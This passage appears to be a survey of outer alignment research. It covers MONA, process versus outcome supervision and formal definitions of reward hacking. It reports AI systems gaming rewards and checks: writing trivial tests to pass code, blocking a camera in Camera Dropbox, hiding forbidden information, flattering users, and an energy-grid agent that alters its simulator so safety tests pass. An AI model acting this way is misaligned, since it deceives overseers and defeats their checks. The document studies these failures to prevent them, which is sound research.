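- purely myopic training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ)
- MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns foresight from later rewards. Purely myopic training does not reward preparatory work that helps only later. MONA does reward such work, but only as much as the overseer thinks it deserves.

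Suppose the coding assistant first writes tests for a new feature and then writes code to pass them. A reviewer scores the tests, and the code's score is the share of tests it passes. Easy tests seem inadequate to the reviewer, but almost any code passes them.

| Tests | Approval for the tests | Reward for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

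With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests, by 1.3 to 1.2. MONA favours thorough tests, by 0.5 to 0.3, because the reward for the code affects only how the assistant writes code. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests whenever γ is above two-thirds, so discounting later rewards slightly would not make it favour thorough tests.

Now suppose the reviewer waits to see how the code does, and copies its score back as the approval for the tests. Easy tests then get 1.0 and thorough ones 0.7, so even myopic training favours easy tests. Protection requires both conditions:

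| | Approval from the reviewer's forecast | Approval copied from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward counts | Easy tests | Easy tests |
| Later reward does not count | Thorough tests | Easy tests |

Rohin Shah drew the same distinction in the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about MONA. A reader asked whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. Shah replied that it also meant not propagating rewards backwards in time, which he called "semi-orthogonal": "You can have process-based feedback and still propagate rewards backwards in time." The paper focused mainly on not propagating rewards backwards.

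In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the developers of MONA, said that some people had once used "process supervision" to mean exactly this method. In work on reasoning models, he said, the term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of those rewards. Such training depends on outcomes in the third sense, because a step can earn credit for what it makes possible later.

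### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues express the safety argument as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. They draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a single decision, the incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to something that counts towards the agent's score.

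In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, so there is a path through every later state:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In this diagram, sᵢ is the state that the action immediately affects. Under MONA, the agent optimizes only the reward and approval for the current step, so it has control incentives on the immediate state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. When it writes tests, it gains nothing by making the code easier to write, but it can still gain by misleading the reviewer about how good the tests are.

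The theorem assumes that nothing after the current step affects the approval. If the reviewer waited for the code before scoring the tests, the diagram would need an arrow from the later state to the approval, and the incentive would return.

The theorem also describes what training rewards, which does not determine what the trained system will do. An action that looks good immediately may happen to set up a later reward hack. An agent with a longer horizon does not always earn a higher total reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

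### Where approval comes from

The central rule is that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". The overseer may ask the agent to explain itself, commission a forecast or spend thousands of hours researching what an action might lead to. The rule excludes step scores learned from final outcomes. Shah would relax it slightly for agents that operate computers. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, he recommended letting the overseer see an action's immediate effect, such as the page a click opens, because this seemed safe and would prevent simple mistakes.

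Supervision can depend on outcomes even when the supervisor never observes them, because a forecast can carry the same information. A reviewer who predicted the code's score perfectly, and approved tests accordingly, would give 1.0 to the easy tests and 0.7 to the thorough ones without waiting for any code. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best possible policy if approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn. They offer this as evidence that myopic training can be competitive. But if the reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and the same proof implies that MONA would learn to exploit it too.

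Filan pointed out that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees a high score but not the bad way it will be achieved. An overseer who doesn't realise that easy tests will lead to a high score has no reason to favour them, and one who understands how they produce it will reject them. Lindner thought a person imagining how a plan will unfold was unlikely to foresee the score without foreseeing how it comes about, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, where people bet on results.

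Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Very safe, but rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| 2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | Allows any plan whose value the overseer can see |
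| 3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee a reward hack and count it as success |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Excludes only hacks that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer copies the calculations of ordinary training | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

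Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The first three sources use forecasts and the last three involve playing the task out, but safety changes more gradually than this division suggests. For example, a market whose traders predict every loophole would give an agent much the same incentives as the real outcome.

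### Writing tests and blocking cameras

The main experiments resemble the two-step example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code. Another language model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but was not told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. The model already programmed too well to improve much, so they instructed it to act as a "bad programmer", which they believe subtly affected its learning.

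After about 500 training steps, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, so code that returned its input unchanged passed. The MONA models earned less reward during training, but their code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both groups received the same feedback on each step and tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

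The result depends partly on a preference for thorough tests that the researchers had not asked for. Filan observed that an easy test can be correct, so scoring tests only on correctness would rate easy and thorough ones equally. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, much as a human reviewer would find ten copies of one test odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness. In the worked example, the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 represents this preference. Without the gap, MONA would not favour either kind of test, and the result would depend on which kind the model already tended to write.

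For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid. The designers want the agent to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The simulated overseer based its approval on the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in only one box, so the intended behaviour was already built into the approval.

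Agents that optimised over more steps (a longer horizon) were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. In another test, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, because the agent was already hacking, so a failure to discover the hack can't explain the result.

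In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined where approval comes from. He confirmed the original contrast using the DeepMind team's released data, then replaced the ideal approval with an imperfect, learned one. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to an attempt with the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to an attempt with hacking, and he used the difference between their estimates as approval.

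| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training might have produced either competence or hacking. His best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. The results do suggest that good approval is hard to learn, even on a four-by-four grid.

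In a third DeepMind experiment, about loan decisions, ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to pass on forbidden information in a hidden form. MONA prevented this unless approval was based on playing out the decision. Farquhar and colleagues also built a game of repeated auctions, expecting ordinary training to make two agents collude. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate but never learned to do so consistently, so the game could not be used to test whether MONA helps.

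### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. For example, a chatbot can earn high approval for each reply by telling users what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, because the system has fewer ways to mislead its overseer and less opportunity to reach situations that people do not understand.

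That argument depends on what counts as a step. If the coding assistant wrote its tests and code in one step and received one reward for both, myopic and ordinary training would be the same. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which they think the model can neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan they could not recover from. For example, they might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. He also said that training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, since developers typically optimise one response at a time.

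### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that its overseer cannot recognize as good, just as the process-based business adviser passed over an unfamiliar market. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. The researchers think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, and in 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

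Filan thought Move 37 was a less damaging example than it appears. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and the commentators seemed to understand it after some thought. People can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. Filan proposed measuring how much training on approval limits performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it could surpass that player.

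Byrnes expects much greater drawbacks for very capable AI. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah told him that MONA was the same idea Byrnes had described in 2023, so his objections apply to both. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he imagines a system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how hot its factory gets when tempering steel for bolts. The system is optimising only how the proposal looks, not whether the aeroplane flies. To guide it well, the overseer would have to recognise that this question, out of perhaps a million similar ones, is the one that advances the project. Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this without redoing much of the work.

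The overseer also cannot tell whether a system that requests information really needs it. For example, the system might propose buying a $225 safety standard on the grounds that it is unsure of the rules on lasers, and the overseer could not check whether it is unsure. Training therefore favours requests that seem likely to resolve the system's uncertainty, whether or not they do. Byrnes concludes that the system might be unable to accomplish anything significant. He based this on a particular expectation of how advanced AI will work, and worried that his objections might have good answers.

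Part of the disagreement is about how much an overseer can know. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval exactly matches the reward the expert would go on to earn after each action. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the overseer did it alone, because someone who has not followed the work cannot make such accurate forecasts. In reply to a similar worry, Shah argued that mistakes need not accumulate. An overseer might wrongly approve of opening a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then approve of going back. This is plausible for a booking, where the overseer can easily see that something has gone wrong, but less reassuring for the aeroplane.

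### Ngo's doubts about myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that rewarding actions one at a time does not remove the incentive for long-term manipulation if the overseer is thinking about the long term. In Ngo's example, as Filan recounts it, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it will sell well. But the book will be propaganda for AI, and the overseer either fails to notice this or has already been persuaded by it. The approval then rewards the start of a harmful plan, although no later reward has reinforced it.

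Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could be optimal even under myopic training. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps of a plan to deceive people usually look odd, and a system that does not already have such a plan has no reason to take them. Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story about an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to make one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines enjoying it, approves, and so encourages stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the story's logic. He thought the outcome had affected the approval, and the question was how often this would happen in practice.

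A system might also plan ahead even if training does not reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that thinks about its own goals within a single step and chooses an action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this reasoning, but training might still select agents that do it, because they do well at their tasks in other respects. Byrnes expects something similar, because a system that predicts its overseer's judgement needs expectations about the future and may come to care about what it expects.

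## Does outcome-based supervision imply an outer alignment failure?

Outcome-based supervision does not by itself imply an outer alignment failure. Whether feedback is based on the final result or, as in process-based supervision, on the steps towards it, the behaviour that scores best may or may not be what the designers want.

| | Well specified | Badly specified |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-based** | Winning at Go; a proof that a proof checker accepts | Users' reported satisfaction |
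| **Process-based** | Competent review of simple steps | A step score for whatever looks right |

### Examples of each combination

Rewarding a Go program for winning is outcome-based supervision in every sense researchers use. Farquhar and colleagues call this reward "perfectly specified", and say it is why AlphaGo's baffling Move 37 was brilliant and not an exploit. This assumes that the program can only place stones. If it could also drug its opponent's tea, like the chess robot in the objection to Hubinger's draft, winning would no longer be safe to reward.

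A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the designers have stated the right theorem and want only a valid proof, it does not matter how the system found it. This feedback is outcome-based, even though the checker reads every line, because the proof is the system's output and the feedback does not depend on the search that produced it.

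Reported satisfaction is a poor objective because, as in Uesato and colleagues' example, a system can also raise it by manipulating its users.

Competent review of simple steps can be a good objective. In the ticket problem, a reviewer who reads each line would catch the false step about the discount. If the reviewer also checks that the last line answers the question, only sound and complete solutions get full marks. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the result as reasoning "endorsed by humans", but the endorsed reasoning is correct only while the reviewers can tell good steps from bad ones. Automated reviewers have the same limitation. Agrawal and colleagues found that a trained scorer's ratings matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, but that it gave low scores to many correct solutions to harder problems.

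In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show how badly step scores can fail. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only the scores of a process reward model. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were right. The low accuracy is less telling than the near-perfect scores, because a small model would struggle with such problems anyway. The researchers attribute about 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style. With one scorer, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With another, built to find the first wrong step, it learned to avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing of substance.

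Human reviewers make a similar error when they give their highest ratings to flattering replies.

### Why researchers link the two ideas

Ought presented its contrast between process and outcomes as a restatement of outer alignment difficulties. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of a search engine. Developers could train it to return documents that users rate highly, or they could break the question of whether a result is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a component for each. The first approach can be gamed because the ratings do not fully distinguish results that seem good from results that are good.

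This argument assumes that the available measure of success for the task is only a proxy. This is plausible for long-term forecasting or government policy, where Ought most wanted to use AI, but false for Go. Ought also thought small amounts of outcome-based optimisation would probably be acceptable.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes says that judging proposed steps before anyone carries them out "directly and straightforwardly mitigates outer misalignment", because it avoids rewarding a system for gaining power in the world. He concedes that such audits also train the system to propose steps that look better than they are. The system's explanations might gradually turn into manipulation, or into disinformation where the auditors cannot check the facts. But he accepts Karnofsky's argument that this tendency is unlikely to lead to an AI system escaping control. On this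 account, the process-based objective is still badly specified, but its errors are less dangerous.

### Fixed objectives and capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides a stronger link. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. It argues that under certain conditions almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough.

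Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator could correct the reward once someone noticed, but there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

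The formal model has a true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences, and a proxy, which the agent maximises. The main theorem assumes that:

- both rewards depend only on the outcome, which can be a whole history of observations;
- the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment;
- the agent knows how its actions lead to outcomes and finds the policy that is best for the proxy;
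- the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent and have the same distribution, so that knowing one gives no information about another;
- the true rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does no harm. The second is the value of fully optimising an arbitrary objective, which could mean rearranging the world for a purpose nobody shares. They expect the second value to be far lower than the first, and count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold V between the two.

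If I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward, avoiding catastrophe requires

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

Here q is the value of optimising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. D(V, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and grows as q approaches zero. The number p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over environments. Roughly, the designer has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes before one turns out to be achievable.

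If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues envision far more data for the coding agent, with perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to list. The bound reaches that scale only if q is extremely small, so the conclusion depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are.

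It also depends on how far preferences generalise. In Go, one short rule determines the score of every final position, so the rewards are not independent. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes that share a reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help the coding agent much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. In Go, however, all wins belong to one group, and a strong player can usually reach one of them, so the designer needs to supply very little information.

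The paper assumes a capable agent, one that knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. An agent that acts at random or follows a simple policy is safe in this model. Another theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalised for departing from uninformed behaviour. However little information the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength gives better results than uninformed behaviour, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. When the conditions of both theorems hold, a proxy with too little information can therefore be useful under weak optimisation but catastrophic under full optimisation.

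None of this shows that scoring actions is safe, since the theorem does not cover deontological objectives. The paper also acknowledges that consequentialist objectives would let a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Another remedy it suggests is to keep updating the objective as the agent acts and people respond.

### Means rewarded as ends

In an earlier paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed that rewarding progress can be as harmful as rewarding a flawed result. They study a reward function that mixes what a person wants for its own sake with what the person values as a means to it.

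Their example has three states, which we can call start, halfway and goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M. At each step, the agent can move or stay. Moving from the start succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from halfway always reaches the goal, after which the agent returns to the start. The best policy is always to move, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to move to halfway and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

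The value of a state is the total extra reward an agent can expect from being there if it acts as well as possible from then on. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the values are 0 at the start, 97.1 at halfway and 99.0 at the goal. Halfway is unpleasant, but it is valuable because the goal is one step away. Now suppose the learned reward is 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
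|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Move to halfway and stay | −1 | 3.90 |

The learned reward favours the worst policy. With these numbers, anything over about 2 per cent of value in the mixture is enough. The paper's general definition says that a learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if, apart from changes of scale and a constant,

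r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*, with β greater than 0 and at most 1

Its main theorem states that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every optimal policy for r̂ earns −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The mixture can arise from ordinary human feedback. People choosing between two short pieces of behaviour tend to consider where each one leads, but standard methods assume they consider only the reward already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves by where they lead, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward becomes the value function plus a constant.

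The main theorem covers only the three-state example, but the paper identifies two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent cannot return often to the most rewarding states, and it can linger in states that are valuable but unrewarding. Earlier researchers had seen similar behavior in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions briefly, but never for long enough to cure them.

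These results do not contradict the 2026 paper. A sum of scores for the states an agent visits still depends only on what happened, so it is a consequentialist objective by that paper's definition. Adding scores for progress gives the agent more frequent feedback but does not remove the danger.

### Training each step alone or summing the scores

The three-state example also shows how much depends on how training uses a score. Suppose an overseer scores each action by the value of the state it leads to, and every forecast is exactly right. If training considers each step alone, the agent learns the best policy, because moving always scores higher than staying. At halfway, moving scores 99.0 and staying scores 97.1. At the start, moving scores 0.97 on average and staying scores 0.

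If training instead maximises the sum of the scores, staying at halfway earns 97.1 at every step, while always moving averages about 1.9. The agent therefore learns the worst policy from the same correct forecasts. So MONA's overseer can safely reward foresight only if later scores do not count towards earlier actions. Training each step separately does not protect against a forecast that is wrong about which action is better.

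Some step scores can still favour the right behaviour when summed, as Jia and colleagues' result about advantages implies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider the optimal advantage, which compares each action with the best one available. The best action always scores 0 and the others score less, so an agent cannot accumulate reward by lingering. Staying at halfway has an advantage of −1.97, so the summed scores still favour moving.

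A learned approximation is less reliable. Suppose an error adds 2.5 to both actions at halfway, so that moving scores 2.5 and staying scores 0.53. An agent trained on each step alone still moves, because the error does not change the order, but an agent that maximises the sum stays, because it collects 0.53 at every step instead of an average of about 0.02. Knox and colleagues found that such errors matter when the best action in some state no longer scores 0, and that the damage depends on how much reward an agent can collect by looping. They recommend choosing the action with the highest score at each step.

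Experiments with language models provide some support. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a process reward model and compared two ways of combining its scores. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the model began describing how to approach a problem without solving it. When they used the lowest score in each solution, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and performance improved. Reward hacking still appeared at step 270, when the model produced replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Changing how the scores were combined therefore delayed the failure but did not correct the reward model.

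How scores are combined matters even when the feedback covers a single response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rewards based on checklists. With a weighted sum, a response that misses a critical requirement can make up the lost reward by meeting several easier ones. If the reward for a group of criteria instead depends on meeting all of them, a response can't make up for missing one by meeting others in the group, even though the criteria are the same.

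A list of scores is therefore not an objective we can judge as outer aligned or misaligned until we know how the scores combine and which actions each one reinforces. Hubinger's test depends on which policies are optimal, and in the three-state example the optimal policy changes from the best to the worst depending on whether training sums the scores. We do not need to know how strongly training optimises, because the test considers only the optimum. But an objective that fails at the optimum may still be useful for an agent too weak or too constrained to reach it.

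## What would precise definitions have to state?

Most definitions of outer alignment leave some conditions implicit, such as how close to optimal a policy must be. Several researchers have formally defined either alignment itself or reward hacking, where a system scores well through behaviour its designers would not want, but each definition specifies only some of these conditions.

### Judging a loss function by the trained model

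*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of alignment for classifiers, such as a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A developer chooses a loss function ℓ and uses it to train a model f. The model gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. A decision rule d turns these probabilities into a single diagnosis. The utility u(a, y) measures how good it is to give diagnosis a when the truth is y.

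- **External alignment:** f and d together achieve the highest possible expected utility, E[u(d(f(x)), y)], where x is the X-ray.
- **Internal alignment:** f achieves the best possible score on ℓ.

Neither term exactly matches its older counterpart. External alignment, like outer alignment, compares an objective with what people want, but it depends on the model that training produces, while Hubinger's 2020 definition of outer alignment depends only on optimal models. Internal alignment concerns how well training minimises the loss, not goals inside the model.

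Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to use a loss function that penalises missed cases 99 times as heavily. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on an unweighted loss and correcting the probabilities afterwards. If the model puts the probability of pneumonia at q, the corrected figure is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This is above one half whenever q is above 1 per cent. Over five training runs, the correction gave a lower weighted loss on test images (0.749 versus 0.805) and a higher utility (0.309 versus 0.292). For two other conditions visible on chest X-rays, the loss was again lower but average utility was the same.

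The paper attributes the result to the effect of weighting on learning. Under the weighted loss, the best prediction is 0.92 for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50 per cent chance, so the model gains little by learning to tell these patients apart. Training on an objective that expresses exactly what a developer wants can therefore produce a worse system, by the developer's own standard, than training on a different objective. The weighted loss passes a test that considers only optimal models, because a model that learned perfectly would give the best diagnoses, but it fails the external test because real models learn imperfectly.

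This definition specifies the utility function, the data and the decision rule. It does not cover situations unlike the data, or systems that can do more than classify. The experiments show only that one loss function did better than another, not that either reached the highest possible utility.

### Rankings of policies

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, one expressing what the designers want (the true reward) and one that they train on (the proxy). If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards that policy π can expect under each, the pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

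J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The definition does not mention optimal policies, because training may stop before reaching one. In the cleaning robot example, the owner values all three rooms equally. A reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

Being unhackable and being outer aligned are different properties. Suppose the robot earns 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 for each of the other two rooms. The pair is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning only the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the latter. Yet the only optimal policy is to clean the whole house, which is what the owner wants. A reward function that gives the same reward for everything is unhackable with respect to any other, but it makes every policy optimal, including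 the worst.

If Π contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The same holds if Π is limited to policies close to the optimum. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it underrates are ones that training would never produce. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

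Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this leaves almost no proxy unhackable. Their objection holds for the set of all policies, although Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with some variety, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy:

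J(π, R) < J(π_base, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

Here R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy. One traffic simulation used average speed as a proxy for short journey times. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, which kept traffic on the main road flowing freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

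Suppose the base policy in the running example is Weak. Every patch by Weak that the reviewer merges is useful, so M and Q correlate perfectly. The only optimal policy for M is Pressuring, whose patches are useful 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for Weak, so M is hackable. But the definition measures improvement over the base policy, so if the company had started from an assistant whose patches were useful only 40 per cent of the time, M would not count as hackable, although Pressuring would behave just as badly.

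Its advantage is that it leads to a guarantee. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The term χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. The guarantee does not apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does, so it does not apply to Pressuring.

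*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It restates the definition with "the" optimal policy where the original has "some" optimal policy. The change matters when more than one policy is optimal, as Useful and Intrusive both are under Q, because the original condition counts the worse of the two.

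### Optimising power

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) adds a variable, k, for how strongly an agent optimises. A function f gives the value people place on each state of the world, and g gives the value the agent places on it. Ωₖ(g, p) is the probability distribution over states after an agent with optimising power k has pursued g from a starting distribution p. When k is zero, the distribution stays at p. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and the probability eventually concentrates on the states where g is highest.

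The agent's function g is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser that meets these conditions, the expected value of f ends up at η or below. One example is an agent that controls two switches on a railway:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
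| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states. Suppose all four are equally likely at first, and optimisation multiplies each state's weight by e^(kg). The expected value to people is then 0.50 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and almost 0 at k = 100. A weak optimiser with these values does limited harm, but a strong one almost always causes the crash.

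Cross and colleagues ask how closely g must match f to exclude such functions. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic g exists unless the agent must agree with people about every state. For example, a world of twenty switches has over a million states, so permitting disagreement about even one state in a million allows a catastrophic g. In a continuous world, a catastrophic g exists if any disagreement is permitted, however small.

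Even an agent that cares about everything people care about may weigh those things differently than they do. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

As Cross and colleagues point out, these results show that a catastrophic g is possible but not how likely training is to produce one, and the g they construct for the continuous case is not a natural function to learn. Their model also has no separate training objective, so a bad g could result from a bad objective or from bad generalisation. The model describes how well an agent's values match people's, which is the combined result of outer and inner alignment.

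### A general form for outer alignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) give the existing formula closest to a complete definition in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. They assume a verifier that labels any course of events acceptable or unacceptable. They call a reward function (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum leads to acceptable events with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting ε and δ to zero gives what they take to be the usual verbal definition, that no optimal policy is catastrophic.

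A more general form can also accommodate definitions that require only some or most of the best policies to be good. It is a synthesis, and none of these researchers has proposed it. Let J(π) be the average score of policy π on the objective, and J* the highest score of any policy in Π. The near-optimal policies are

Near(ε) = {π in Π : J(π) ≥ J* − ε}

If A is the set of acceptable policies and μ gives each policy a weight, the objective is outer aligned when

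μ(Near(ε) ∩ A) / μ(Near(ε)) ≥ c

In words, acceptable policies must make up at least a share c of the near-optimal ones. The weights could reflect how likely training is to find each policy. Anyone using the formula has to make seven choices:

| Choice | Place in the formula | Some options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of good behaviour | A | The designers' intentions, people's judgements, a true reward |
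| Objective | The score that J averages | The rule as written, or as training implements it |
| Situations | The distribution J averages over | Training, deployment or both |
| Class of policies | Π | All functions, or those close to a base policy |
| Which optima must be good | c and μ | All (c = 1), most, or at least one (any share above zero) |
| Nearness to the optimum | ε | Zero or more |
| Tampering | The score after interference | What the record shows, or what it would have shown |

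An objective as implemented can differ from the one written down, as it did when Composer's developers discarded examples with invalid commands.

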